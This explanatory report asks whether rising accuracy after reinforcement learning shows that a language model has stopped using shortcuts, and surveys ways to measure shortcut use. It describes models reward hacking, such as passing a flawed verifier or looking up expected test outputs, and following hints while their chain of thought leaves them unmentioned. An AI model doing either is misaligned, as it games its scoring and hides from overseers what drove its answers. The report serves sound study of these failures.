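# Does higher accuracy after reinforcement learning show that a model has stopped taking shortcuts?

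## What is a shortcut, and what would it mean for training to suppress it?

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the kinds of attempts that earn rewards more likely. Developers use it to raise language models' scores in mathematics, programming and questions about images. Suppose a model answers 1,000 multiple-choice geometry questions, each with a diagram, and gets 580 right. After reinforcement learning, it gets 710 right. It may now read angles and lengths in the diagrams that it used to overlook. Or it may have become better at picking the likely answer from the wording of the question and the four options, without using the diagram. The score is 71% either way, so the score alone can't show which happened. The difference matters to anyone who plans to use the model on questions that can't be answered from their wording.

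### How the training works

The model being trained is called the *policy*. It assigns a probability to each possible reply to a prompt. A *rollout* is a prompt together with one reply sampled from the policy, and the *reward* is the reply's numerical score. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents this as a simplified version of classical reinforcement learning, in which an agent takes a series of actions and each one changes its surroundings. With a language model, the whole reply, which may include pages of working, usually counts as one action and receives one reward.

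In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program or model called a *verifier* decides whether an answer earns reward. The research institute Ai2 introduced the name in *Tulu 3* (2024), which gave a fixed positive reward if the answer was verifiably correct and zero if not. For GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the verifier compared the final number in the reply with the known solution and ignored the working above it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the AI developer DeepSeek, followed the same principle. Its reward for reasoning tasks depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning and answer were in the required places. DeepSeek deliberately left the content of the reasoning unconstrained. During training, the model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. That accuracy measures only how often the final answer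 was right, though such a large gain can lead readers to infer more.

In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), DeepSeek's training algorithm, the model answers each question several times (16 times in DeepSeek's runs) and the verifier scores each reply. Training raises the probability of replies that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest. Suppose that 5 of 16 replies to a geometry question give the correct angle, 3 because the model worked it out from the diagram and 2 because it guessed from the wording. All 5 receive the same credit. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that when every reply in a group earns the same reward, the comparison produces no learning signal. So if the model always gets a question right by guessing, training on that question does not discourage the guessing.

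### Shortcuts, and how often a model takes them

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons are always at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new pictures with the same layout but drops to random guessing when the layout changes, because it has learned location and ignored shape. A rule based on shape and a rule based on location get the same score when the test pictures have the same layout as the training pictures.

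*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has not settled on one formal definition of a shortcut. In this report, a *shortcut* is a route to an answer or a reward that bypasses the evidence or work the task was meant to require. A model that takes a shortcut can still be right. This definition is slightly wider than that of Geirhos and colleagues because it does not require the shortcut to fail on another test.

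*Accuracy* is the share of attempts scored as correct, however the model reached them. The *shortcut rate* is the share of attempts, on a stated set of tasks, in which the model takes the shortcut. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) reports a shortcut rate for robot policies that learn from demonstrations. In the training data, each of two tasks had its own camera viewpoint. The test swapped the viewpoints, and the shortcut rate was the percentage of swapped episodes in which the robot attempted the task associated with the viewpoint instead of the one named in the instruction. A robot can also fail by doing neither task, so a low success rate doesn't necessarily mean a high shortcut rate. The rate has to be measured on swapped episodes because, without the swap, following the viewpoint and following the instruction lead to the same task.

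Shortcuts differ in what they bypass. Some models ignore the evidence. In *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?*, Xu (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to answer questions about videos, rewarding it almost entirely for correct answers. To see whether the model used the video, Xu shuffled the frames of the test clips to destroy the order of events and counted how often the answer stayed the same. It stayed the same on roughly 75–78% of the questions early in training and on about 91% a few dozen steps later.

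Others *follow an irrelevant cue*. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that could search the web or run Python code on a mixture of factual questions and mathematics problems. In one run, every factual question carried a label resembling an entry in a web index. When they later attached the label to GSM8K problems, for which a web search is no help, the model searched on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% of the same problems without the label. Accuracy was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it, so the change in behaviour would have been hard to notice from accuracy alone. The model could still receive the reward after running a pointless search and discarding the result.

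A model can also *exploit the verifier*. If the verifier for a programming task runs the code on a fixed list of test cases, a program that just looks up the expected outputs will pass. This is *reward hacking*, earning reward through a flaw in the scoring. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines it as optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward in a way that leads to poor performance by the true reward. DeepSeek gave this risk as a reason for using fixed rules instead of learned reward models in its reasoning tasks. The program that looks up outputs is wrong but scored as right, whereas the model that guesses the angle from the wording in the geometry case gives an answer that is right.

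### What "the shortcut is gone" can mean

Suppose the developer of the geometry model investigates by writing 200 questions in which the wording suggests one answer and the diagram shows another. The model gives the answer suggested by the wording on 80 of them before training and 30 after, and she concludes that the shortcut is gone. The drop could mean at least four things.

Taken literally, suppression means that the rate fell on this test from 40% to 15%. The test has 200 questions in one format, and another set might give a different figure.

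It is also possible that *the opportunity vanished*. If the second round of testing used freshly written questions with neutral wording, the model had nothing to follow. Geirhos and colleagues distinguish the shortcut opportunities in a dataset from the decision rule a model forms from them, and they retell an anecdote that illustrates the difference. Rats in a maze seemed to tell apart shades of colour that their eyes should hardly be able to distinguish, but they were smelling the paint. The ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for smell, though the rats were presumably still ready to use smell whenever it helped. A model in the same position will return to relying on the wording once it is informative again.

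The detector may also have missed the shortcut. The trained model may have stopped relying on the wording and started relying on another giveaway, such as the order of the options, that the 200 questions do not test. Every detector has such gaps. Xu describes the frame-shuffling score as a proxy for watching, but it measures only whether answers change when the frames are reordered. A model that answered from whichever frame came first might well change its answer after a shuffle, and the score would then count that as watching the video.

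Finally, *the tendency itself may have weakened*. The wording still gives the answer away and relying on it would still earn the reward, but the model now reads the diagram more often. Only this is *suppression*, a fall in the model's tendency to take the shortcut when it is available and would earn the reward. The other three can each lower the measured rate, or leave no rate to measure, in a model that would take the shortcut as often as before if it had the chance. Several methods measure this rate, and they differ in how well they separate suppression from the other three.

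### The inference from accuracy

The geometry developer wrote 200 special questions. It would take far less work to use the score she already had and infer from the rise in accuracy that training suppressed the shortcut.

There is a good argument that rewarding right answers discourages shortcuts that cause errors. A model that guesses from the wording will be wrong whenever the wording misleads, so a reward for right answers indirectly rewards reading the diagram. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of this argument. It divides replies into those whose written reasoning is accurate and complete and those whose reasoning is not, and it assumes that sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often. The group average that GRPO compares each reply with then lies between the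 two success rates. Replies with sound reasoning score above it in expectation and the others score below it, so each update shifts probability towards sound reasoning, even though the verifier does not check the reasoning.

Suppose the geometry model is right 80% of the time when it reads the diagram and 40% of the time when it guesses, and it does each half of the time. Its average accuracy is 60%, so replies based on the diagram score 20 points above average and guesses score 20 points below. As training continues, the share of replies based on the diagram grows and accuracy rises from 60% towards 80%. In this example, rising accuracy would show that the model was taking the shortcut less often.

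Some experimental evidence agrees with this picture. Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model after RLVR with its base model, and counted a success only when both the answer and the reasoning were correct. A second language model judged the reasoning, with manual checks on its reliability. The trained model did better whether it had one attempt at a problem or as many as 1,024. Yang and colleagues penalised a shortcut directly, by adding a penalty for each tool call that a judging model considered unnecessary. On the labelled GSM8K problems, the rate of web searches fell from 40.1% to 0.2% while accuracy rose from 83.0% to 92.8%. The drop in searches can't explain all of that gain, because accuracy also rose from 84.4% to 88.8% on the unlabelled problems, where the model had hardly searched in the first place, but the gain was larger on the problems where the model had been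 using the shortcut.

However, both groups observed how the models reached their answers rather than inferring it from accuracy. Wen and colleagues graded the reasoning, and Yang and colleagues counted the searches. Even if removing a shortcut removes errors, a drop in errors does not show that a shortcut was removed, because errors can also fall for other reasons, such as better guessing.

The theorem does not close this gap, because it assumes the decisive point, which is that the intended route earns reward more often than the shortcut. Wen and colleagues justify this assumption by the strong logical habits that a model picks up from its pre-training text. That is plausible for mathematics problems with no giveaway in them, but much less plausible for a task where the shortcut works well and the model is still unreliable at the intended route. If the shortcut earns reward more often, every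 sign in the proof flips and GRPO pushes towards the shortcut. Mroueh (2025) proves in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that repeated rounds of GRPO raise the probability of success above that of the starting model, but success in that proof means any answer the verifier accepts, including a guess.

A correlation between accuracy and honest work before training is weak evidence that the two still go together afterwards. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates with the true reward under the policy that training starts from, and warns that optimising the proxy can break the correlation. In a similar case, *RightDiff* (2026) compares two models that learned to judge which of two responses is better. One earned reward only for correct verdicts, while the other also earned reward for basing its verdicts on differences that matched a reference explanation.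 Over 200 training steps, both reached similar rewards for their verdicts, but the first model's match with the reference evidence steadily declined.

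## How can accuracy rise while the shortcut stays or grows?

The geometry developer's score averages over attempts where the model reads the diagram and attempts where it guesses from the wording. Simple algebra separates the effect of guessing less often from the effects of guessing better and reading diagrams better.

### Accuracy as a weighted average

Let s be the shortcut rate, a_S the accuracy of the attempts that take the shortcut, and a_N the accuracy of the attempts that don't. Overall accuracy, A, is then

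A = s·a_S + (1 − s)·a_N

If 40 of 100 attempts take the shortcut and half of those are right, 20 right answers come from the shortcut and the rest come from the other 60 attempts. The equation holds by definition whenever each attempt takes one route or the other. Wen and colleagues use it in their proof, with sound and unsound reasoning as the two routes. Yang and colleagues write a tool-using model's expected reward as a similar sum, in which each term is the probability of choosing a tool times the probability of success with it.

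Training can change s, a_S and a_N all at once. Demographers have long faced the same problem with death rates: one country can have a higher death rate than another because its people are older, or because people of any given age die more often. In 1955 the sociologist and demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for dividing such a difference into the two parts. As Oaxaca and Sierminska explain in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (2025), she valued each part at the simple average of the two populations. Here the two populations are the model's attempts before and after training, and the route takes the place of age:

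change in A = (change in s) × (mean a_S − mean a_N) + (mean s) × (change in a_S) + (1 − mean s) × (change in a_N)

Each mean is the average of the values before and after training. The term with the change in s is the part of the accuracy change due to switching routes. The other two terms are the part due to changes in accuracy within each route. A reader can do this calculation for any experiment that reports the shortcut rate and the accuracy of each route before and after training.

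### Accuracy up, shortcut use up

Suppose training raises the share of attempts that use the shortcut from 40% to 50%. It also raises accuracy from 50% to 60% on those attempts, and from 60% to 80% on attempts that use the intended route. Overall accuracy rises 14 points, from 0.40 × 0.50 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 56% to 0.50 × 0.60 + 0.50 × 0.80 = 70%, even though the model takes the shortcut more often.

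The switch towards the shortcut contributed 0.10 × (0.55 − 0.70), or −1.5 points. Better accuracy within the routes contributed 0.45 × 0.10 + 0.55 × 0.20, or +15.5 points. This split depends on the midpoint convention. Kitagawa also had a version with a separate interaction term, which would give −1.0 points for the switch, +16.0 for accuracy within the routes and −1.0 for the interaction between them. The midpoint version divides that interaction equally between the two parts. In both versions, the gain comes from accuracy within the routes.

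Part of the accuracy gain comes from the shortcut, because a model can get better at guessing. In *SEEPHYS PRO*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) masked every training image, and accuracy still rose on test problems whose images were not masked.

A similar pattern appears in a real case where both routes are legitimate. Qwen2.5-Math models solve some mathematics problems by writing code and others by reasoning in ordinary language. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) reports that RLVR steadily replaced code with language. Language had been more accurate on the training problems, but code had initially been more accurate on Minerva, a test set with many physics problems. At those starting accuracies, the switch alone would have lowered the Minerva score. Yet single-attempt accuracy on Minerva rose from 16.8% to 24.0% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and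 from 11.6% to 29.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

Sometimes the switch from code to language does account for most of a gain. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the general-purpose Qwen2.5 base model improved at mathematics mainly by making this switch. The two findings concern the same switch in related models, and accuracy rose in both, so a reader could not have told from accuracy alone which gain came from the switch.

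### Accuracy down, shortcut use down

Now suppose that the shortcut is right 90% of the time and the intended route 60% of the time, and that neither figure changes. If the shortcut rate falls from 40% to 10%, accuracy falls from 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 72% to 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 63%. The whole 9-point drop comes from the model taking the shortcut less often.

Accuracy can easily rise while a model keeps or strengthens its shortcut if the test questions contain the same giveaways in their wording as the training questions. A developer who saves several versions of the model during training and keeps the highest-scoring one will discard the version that relies least on the wording. That version may do better on questions whose wording gives nothing away, but the test has none.

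### Accuracy flat, shortcut use anywhere

If a_S and a_N are equal, s drops out of the equation. A model that is right 70% of the time by either route scores 70% whether it takes the shortcut on every question or on none.

The tool-use experiment by Yang and colleagues comes close to this. They count a tool as spurious if using it gives no advantage, even if it does no harm. When they added the web-index label to GSM8K problems, the search rate rose by 39.2 percentage points and accuracy fell by 1.4 points. If the label affected accuracy only through the extra searches, searching made an attempt about 3.6 points less likely to be right (1.4 ÷ 39.2).

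In another of their runs, the cue was an instruction to put the final answer between a pair of tags. On GSM8K, it raised the search rate by 9.5 points, and accuracy was 11.8 points lower with the cue than without it. Even if every extra search had turned a right answer into a wrong one, the searches would explain only 9.5 points of the drop, so at least some of it had another cause. Ranking the two cues by the drop in accuracy would suggest that the second caused more searching than the first, when it caused about a quarter as much.

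### Why the reward does not discourage a shortcut that works

So far, the changes in s have been assumptions. Whether training actually raises or lowers s depends on how it assigns credit. In GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, each reply has an *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the rewards in the group spread around their mean. Training makes a reply more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if its advantage is negative.

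Suppose the geometry model answers one question eight times. Four replies guess from the wording, and three of them are right. The other four use the diagram, and one is right. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the group's mean and standard deviation are both 0.5. Each right reply therefore has an advantage of +1, and each wrong reply has an advantage of −1.

| Route | Right | Wrong | Summed advantage |
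|---|---|---|---|
| Guess from the wording | 3 | 1 | +2 |
| Read the diagram | 1 | 3 | −2 |

The update makes guessing more likely and reading the diagram less likely. All that counts is which route was right more often in this group. For any group that contains both routes and both outcomes, the shortcut's total is

n_S × n_N × (r_S − r_N) / (G × σ)

where n_S and n_N are the numbers of replies by each route, r_S and r_N are the shares of them that were right, G is the group size and σ is the standard deviation. The intended route's total is the same number with the opposite sign, because the advantages in a group always sum to zero.

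The exact size of the totals depends on the implementation. *OR Else* (2026) notes that how informative the estimate is depends partly on how the standard deviation is computed, and its formula sets a minimum standard deviation to avoid dividing by a number close to zero. If the variance is computed by dividing by seven instead of eight, the totals in the example become about +1.87 and −1.87. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) compares GRPO with two variants. Dr. GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation, which would make the totals +1 and −1, and DAPO discards groups in which all the rewards are equal. For a group with mixed results, both variants leave the direction of the update unchanged.

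The same arithmetic works against a shortcut that usually fails. If the two rows of the table were swapped, guessing would get −2. This may be why results on hard problems can look better. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) reports an RLVR run on Level 5 problems from the MATH benchmark in which accuracy rose from 0.11 to 0.56, while two measures of reasoning quality rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and from 0.23 to 0.42. The paper suggests this happened because success on harder problems seems to require better intermediate reasoning. That fits the formula, since a model can rarely guess the answer to a hard problem with no giveaway.

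Training does even less to remove a very reliable shortcut, because a group in which every reply is right produces no update. If the model is right 90% of the time on a question, all eight replies will be right in about 43% of groups. Bay and Yearick used recorded success rates for 215,608 mathematics problems to estimate that 44% of groups of eight would be entirely right or entirely wrong. After 180 steps of a training run by Wen and colleagues, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, but a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning.

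When two ways of answering work equally well, training can still favor the more common one. Nguyen and colleagues show that, for a simple policy that chooses among a fixed set of actions, the likelier of two correct actions receives larger updates. Suppose that in a group of eight replies, five guess correctly, one reads the diagram correctly and two stop without answering. All six correct replies have the same positive advantage, so guessing receives five times as much total credit as reading the diagram. Both become more common as unfinished replies become rarer, but guessing gains more.

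A reward that depends on the route can change this. Yang and colleagues subtracted 0.5 for each unnecessary tool call. If each of the four guesses in the table lost 0.5, the rewards for guessing would total 1.0 instead of 3.0, the same as for reading the diagram, and the summed advantages would both be zero. In general, the penalty has to be larger than the shortcut's lead in accuracy before the update makes the shortcut less likely. In the experiment with the web-index label, searching had no apparent lead in accuracy, so it is not surprising that a penalty of 0.5 almost eliminated it.

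### Shortcuts on harder questions

In the case where accuracy rose from 56% to 70%, shortcut use did not fall, even though the intended route was more accurate than the shortcut both before and after training. This can happen because GRPO compares replies to the same question, while a_S and a_N are averages over whichever questions the model attempted by each route. If the model guesses mostly on questions it finds hard, the shortcut's average is lowered by the difficulty of those questions as well as by the guessing.

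The table below produces exactly the same figures from 100 attempts, half of them on easy questions and half on hard ones.

| Questions and route | Right answers / attempts before | Right answers / attempts after |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, shortcut | 8 / 10 | 9 / 10 |
| Easy, intended | 32 / 40 | 36 / 40 |
| Hard, shortcut | 12 / 30 | 21 / 40 |
| Hard, intended | 4 / 20 | 4 / 10 |

Before training, the two routes are equally accurate on the easy questions, but on the hard ones the shortcut is right 40% of the time and the intended route only 20%. The reward therefore favours the shortcut on hard questions, and its share of the attempts there grows from 60% to 80%. This is hidden when easy and hard questions are pooled, because the intended route then looks more accurate, with 36 of 60 attempts right compared with 20 of 40 for the shortcut.

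If the developer does the calculation separately for easy and hard questions and adds the results, the split also changes. The switch of routes contributes about +1.6 points instead of −1.5, and better accuracy within the routes contributes the remaining 12.4. The pooled calculation had the wrong sign because it attributed the effect of harder questions to the shortcut.

Difficulty also exaggerates the improvement in the intended route, whose accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. After training, the model uses that route on fewer hard questions, which would have raised the route's accuracy to 68% even if its accuracy on easy questions and on hard questions had stayed the same. So 8 of the 20 points come from the change in which questions the model attempts by that route, and a developer who attributed the whole rise to better diagram reading would overestimate the improvement. The comparison of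 code and language on Minerva may have the same problem if the model tended to choose code for particular kinds of problem.

The remedy is to compare the routes on the same questions, or at least on questions of similar difficulty. RLVR already samples several replies per question, so the developer can do this wherever the replies to a question include both routes. Xiang and colleagues controlled for difficulty in a different comparison. They wrote each physics problem in several forms, from text alone to a single image containing everything. To check whether models failed on the image because the physics was too hard, they looked only at problems that a model had already solved as text. GPT-5.4 solved 539 problems as text, but only 64.8% of those when the whole problem was an image. Some of that drop may be chance, since a model that solves a problem once won't necessarily solve it again,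 even as text. A second attempt at the text version would show how much.

### Replies that use both routes

The equation assigns each reply to one route, but a reply can use both. The geometry model might read one angle from the diagram, guess another from the wording and combine the two. If 30 of 100 replies are pure guesses, 30 rely only on the diagram and 40 do some of each, the shortcut rate s is 30% or 70%, depending on where the developer puts the mixed replies. She can use three categories, with a separate accuracy for each, or count the steps that bypass the diagram. She has to apply the same rule before and after training, or the change in s may only reflect a change in the rule.

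Training can also reinforce a shortcut when a reply mixes it with sound reasoning. When the reward depends only on the final answer, GRPO gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in a reply the same advantage. If the combined answer is right, training reinforces the guessed angle as strongly as the one the model read. *DeepSeekMath* also tested *process supervision*, in which a second model scores each reasoning step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores for the steps that end at or after it. This can separate a good step from a bad one in the same reply, but only if the scoring model detects that the angle was a guess.

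### Why accuracy can't supply the shortcut rate

Accuracy alone can't determine the three unknowns in the equation. The rise from 56% to 70% is compatible with a shortcut rate that grew from 40% to 50%, as above. It is equally compatible with one that fell from 40% to 20%, if the shortcut's accuracy stayed at 50% and the intended route's rose from 60% to 75%. Knowing a_S and a_N would be enough to calculate the shortcut rate whenever they differ, but measuring them requires sorting the attempts by route, which already makes it possible to count the shortcuts directly.

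The developer must sort replies without regard to whether the answer was right. Failed guesses are the easiest to see, so she might count a reply as a shortcut only when it is wrong and matches the answer suggested by the wording. In the case where shortcut use grew, if every failed guess matches the wording in this way, she would count 20 shortcuts per 100 attempts both before training (half of 40 guesses) and afterwards (40% of 50 guesses). Her measured rate would stay flat while the true rate rose by 10 points, because the model had become better at guessing and her method misses every guess that succeeds.

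## How is shortcut use measured?

Conflict tests are one of five common ways to measure shortcut use. In the geometry developer's 200 questions, for example, the wording suggests one answer and the diagram shows another.

| Measure | What the tester changes | What she counts | What a high value shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual pairs | Adds or removes a cue | The difference in behaviour with and without the cue | The cue influences the model |
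| Evidence removal | Takes away the image or other evidence | Right answers without it (*blind accuracy*) | The model can answer without the evidence |
| Conflict test | Makes the cue point to a wrong answer | Answers that follow the cue | The cue can override the evidence |
| Invariance test | Rewords or redraws the question but keeps its meaning | Answers that change | Answers depend on something irrelevant |
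| Score gap | Adds a stricter score to the one the model can game | Attempts that pass the first and fail the second | The model earns reward for wrong answers |

### Adding a cue

Yang and colleagues used counterfactual pairs when they put a web-index label on mathematics problems and counted the extra searches. If the cue suggests an answer, the tester can count how often the model switches to it. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, first recorded a model's answer to each multiple-choice question, then added a hint favouring one of the other options, chosen at random. The hint was a sentence saying that a Stanford professor thinks that option is the answer, metadata giving it as the answer, or black squares marking it. When the hint used black squares, the question followed worked examples in which black squares marked the right answer.

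On 2,376 school-level science questions, the 4-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 switched to the hinted option 60% of the time with the professor hint, 96% with the metadata hint and 3% with the black squares. A developer who tested only the black squares would have concluded that the model hardly responds to hints.

The two versions of a question differ only in the cue, so a consistent difference in behaviour must come from the cue. However, the comparison misses any use of the cue that leaves the answer unchanged. If a hint points to the answer the model would have reached anyway, the tester can't tell whether the model copied the hint or solved the question.

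Chance can also make a model's answers differ with and without a hint. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels a reply as a shortcut if the model is right with a hint and wrong without it. Suppose a model ignores the hint and gets each question right on 70% of attempts. With one sampled reply to each version, it would still be labelled as taking a shortcut 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of the time. Chance produces the reverse pattern (wrong with the hint, right without it) equally often, so the tester can subtract the rate of the reverse pattern to correct for this. Zaman and Srivastava avoided the problem by having the model always choose its most likely next token, which removes the randomness of sampling.

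### Taking the evidence away

The developer can also delete the diagrams and see how well the model does on the wording alone. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of this kind on 28 models and 1,116 questions with images. The models were right 35.5% of the time with the images and 21.0% without them. They pointed out the missing visual evidence in only 9.2% of the attempts without images.

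High blind accuracy shows that the model can use a shortcut to answer the questions, but not that it does so when it has the image. The geometry model might guess well from the wording without the diagram and still read it when it is available.

The result also depends on how the tester words the prompt and scores empty replies. In *MIRAGE* (2026), GPT-5.1 generally scored lower when told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when asked the question as if the image were there. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 returned an empty reply to 78.9% of questions without the image and 38.4% with it. If the tester marks empty replies as wrong, blind accuracy will be low however well the model could have guessed. Training a model always to answer could then raise its blind accuracy without making it better at guessing, so the developer should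 count empty replies separately.

### Correcting for lucky guesses

Models sometimes answer correctly without the image by luck, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the question gives the answer away. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, at least one of five models was right without the image on 46% of 4,751 questions. Luck could account for many of these successes, because about half of the questions were multiple choice, with between two and ten options. If five models picked at random on four-option questions, at least one would be right 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵).

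Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, correct for luck with a measure they call chance-corrected blind retention:

retention = (a_blind − c) / (a_image − c)

Here a_blind is accuracy without the image, a_image is accuracy with it, and c is the accuracy expected from random guessing. For multiple-choice questions, c is the average of 1/k, where k is the number of options, and for free-form questions it is zero. Retention is the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that remains without the image. A value of 0 means the model does no better than chance without the image, and a value of 1 means it is equally accurate with and without it.

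Ye and colleagues audited a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL before any reinforcement learning of their own. These are three of their multiple-choice results:

| Benchmark | With image | Without image | Chance | Raw ratio | Corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 49.3% | 40.9% | 37.7% | 0.83 | 0.27 |
| MathVerse | 46.5% | 39.4% | 26.0% | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| MMStar | 55.4% | 26.1% | 26.9% | 0.47 | −0.03 |

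The raw ratio divides accuracy without the image by accuracy with it, so it includes answers the model could get right by guessing. The ratio is similarly high on BLINK and MathVerse, but without the image the model beats chance by only 3.2 points on BLINK, compared with 13.4 on MathVerse. BLINK's questions have few options, so guessing alone would give 37.7%. The 95% intervals for chance-corrected retention don't overlap (0.09 to 0.45 for BLINK, 0.57 to 0.74 for MathVerse). On MMStar, the raw ratio is almost one half, even though the model's accuracy without the image is at the level of chance.

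The correction depends on using the right value of c. HallusionBench asks yes/no questions but lets the model answer in its own words. Retention there is 0.79 if c is zero and −0.26 if c is 50%. The ratio also becomes unstable when the model barely beats chance with the image. Another model, InternVL3-9B, beat chance by 2.6 points on one set of questions, and its retention was −2.44, with an interval from about −18 to 6.5.

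Retention can also fall when guessing has not changed. Suppose the geometry model's blind accuracy on four-option questions is 45% before and after training, while its accuracy with the diagrams rises from 58% to 71%. Retention falls from 20/33 = 0.61 to 20/46 = 0.43 because the model now gains more from the diagrams, though it guesses from the wording as well as it did before. The developer should therefore report a_blind and a_image as well as the ratio.

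### Setting the cue against the evidence

Shortcuts are easy to count in a conflict test because an answer that follows the cue can't also be right. For robots, the tester needs a physical criterion. In one setup, Gerigk and colleagues counted a shortcut if the gripper was closer to the wrong bowl than the right one when it first closed. A small model called SmolVLA never took the shortcut in that setup, and neither did a version whose action component had no pretraining. Gerigk and colleagues credit the action component's pretraining with SmolVLA's successes at all three sizes of viewpoint difference. The shortcut rate should be reported with the success rate, because a policy that can't do either task will also have a shortcut rate of zero.

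Some wrong answers match the cue by chance. If the geometry model gets 45% of four-option questions wrong and spreads its errors evenly over the three wrong options, 15% of its answers will match the wrong option that the wording suggests, even if the wording has no influence. The developer can estimate this baseline by asking the same questions with neutral wording.

A conflict test can also underestimate how much the model relies on the cue in ordinary use. The model might detect a plain contradiction between the diagram and the wording and follow the diagram, yet rely on the wording whenever the two agree, as they do in most questions in a normal benchmark.

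### Changing what should not matter

One test for shortcut use is to shuffle a question's options or rename the points in its diagram, which leaves the right answer the same. If the model's answer changes, that suggests it depended on something irrelevant. But sampled answers also vary when the question stays the same, so the developer should ask the model the original question twice and use the difference between those answers as a baseline.

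This test has a major weakness, because a model can give consistent answers by ignoring the evidence. If the geometry model answers from the wording alone, redrawing the diagram will never change its answer, so it will get a perfect score.

Ye and colleagues deal with this by using both relevant and irrelevant changes. Their images show labelled points on a coordinate grid, and a typical question asks for the x-coordinate of the lowest point. In some pairs of images, that point moves sideways and the right answer changes, for example from −1 to 6. In others, the image changes but the answer stays the same. A model that ignores the image can answer both questions correctly in the second kind of pair but not in the first.

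They also built a separate set of 600 pairs in which the two images always have different right answers, and gave credit only when the model got both right. Giving the same answer for both images therefore scores zero. The untrained 3-billion-parameter model got both right on 45.5% of the pairs with the images and on none without them.

### Comparing a loose score with a strict one

The last of the five measures suits reward hacking. Zhang and colleagues trained models with a deliberately flawed verifier that accepted a mathematics answer if it was correct or divisible by 5. They counted an answer as a shortcut if it passed this verifier and failed the original one. In one example, models trained with each verifier found the same two terms, 1 and 15. The model trained with the original verifier added them to get the right answer, 16, while the model trained with the flawed verifier answered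 15.

Every correct answer passes both verifiers, so the shortcut rate is the loose score minus the strict one. Part of the gap can be accidental. If wrong answers were whole numbers with evenly spread last digits, a fifth of them would be divisible by 5, and a model that was right half the time would show a 10-point gap without exploiting the flaw. A model trained without the flaw provides a baseline for this accidental gap.

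The gap doesn't detect when a model takes the shortcut of answering with a multiple of 5 and happens to be right, or any flaw that the two scores share. In programming, where the stricter score might come from test cases the model never saw, a program can fail them because of an ordinary bug or because it looked up the expected outputs.

### Does the model admit to the shortcut?

Instead of building special tests, a developer might read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before its answer, for signs of the shortcut. Hint experiments show that those signs are often missing. Zaman and Srivastava examined cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. For three small models, the chain of thought failed to give the hint as a reason in roughly 80% or more of those cases. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 switched its answer on 1,427 science questions, and the judging model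 found no acknowledgement of the hint in 1,181 of them.

Earlier studies called such a chain of thought unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. Zaman and Srivastava dispute this in a December 2025 paper, arguing that a chain of thought compresses a complicated computation into a short text, so it can leave out the hint and still be faithful in what it includes.

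They replaced chains of thought that didn't mention the hint with an ellipsis to see whether the text affected the answers. In many settings, more than 20% of the answers changed, and in one about 60% did. They also sampled 128 replies per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k replies that followed the hint would mention it. For Gemma 3 with the professor hint, the chance was close to 0.9 at k = 16, but for the metadata and black squares hints it barely rose with k. Finally, they removed the professor hint from the question but gave the model the chain of thought it had written with the hint present. The model still became more likely to choose the hinted option, even though the chain of thought never mentioned the hint.

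The sampling result is weak support. A model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its replies will mention it at least once in 16 tries about 89% of the time, whatever the other replies are like. Zaman and Srivastava answer that the chance of a mention would then have grown similarly for all the hints, but it would stay flat for hints that the model almost never mentions. The last experiment is more convincing because it shows that the written reasoning carried some of the hint's influence.

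In all the contested cases, comparing the model's answers with and without the hint had already shown that the hint changed the answer. Measuring shortcut use in these cases therefore did not require settling the dispute over whether the chains of thought were unfaithful or merely incomplete. A developer who looked only for an admission in the chain of thought would have missed most of these cases either way.

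Researchers also disagree about what counts as an admission. *Lie to Me* (2026) first searches for phrases such as "according to the professor" and accepts any match. If there is no match, three model judges vote. Zaman and Srivastava asked their judge whether the text says that the hint influenced the answer, because a model may mention a hint and then reject it. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) compares three such classifiers on 498 questions, each with five types of hint pointing to a wrong answer, and finds that the measured rate of admission depends on the classifier. Rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

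### How early does the model settle on an answer?

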